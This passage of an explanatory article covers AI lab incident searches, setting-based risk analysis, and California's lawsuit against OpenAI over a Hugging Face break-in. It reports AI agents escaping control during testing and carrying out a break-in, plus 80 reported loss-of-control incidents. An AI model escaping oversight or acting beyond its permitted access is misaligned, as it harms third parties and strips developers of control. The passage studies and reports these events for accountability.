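Nobody knows how many similar incidents remain undiscovered. Anthropic started looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Neither of the two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its response suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The company's first search missed a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others of similar severity. A company that searches this thoroughly may report more incidents than a less careful rival that doesn't search.

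The three cases also favour an analysis of the setting, because all happened during tests or internal use. Companies have safeguards against biological weapons largely because such weapons are on their risk lists. If those safeguards have stopped an attacker, there may be no incident to report.

Hindsight makes every method look better. It is easy to say that a diagram would have revealed the danger once we know that the agents shared a service, and the invented log entry relies on the same knowledge. A fairer comparison would give two teams the description of a new test environment before anyone used it. One team would work from a risk list and the other from the setting, and the company would later compare their predictions with what went wrong.

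### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping and misled the public about the safety of its testing.

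Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation it can prove. Attorney General Rob Bonta cites 80 incidents, a figure that comes from OpenAI's own reports of losing control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks and that no court has ruled on the claims.

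OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out the company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He said the company took misalignment seriously and had made an extensive, transparent effort to address it since the incident. Anthropic's disclosures support his point that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but a common failure can still be foreseeable. OpenAI's technical report says only that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

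The case might lead companies to write less in their hazard logs, because a court could use a log to establish what employees knew and when, including which warnings they misjudged. Courts could discourage this by counting a well-kept log as evidence of care, even when it records a mistake.
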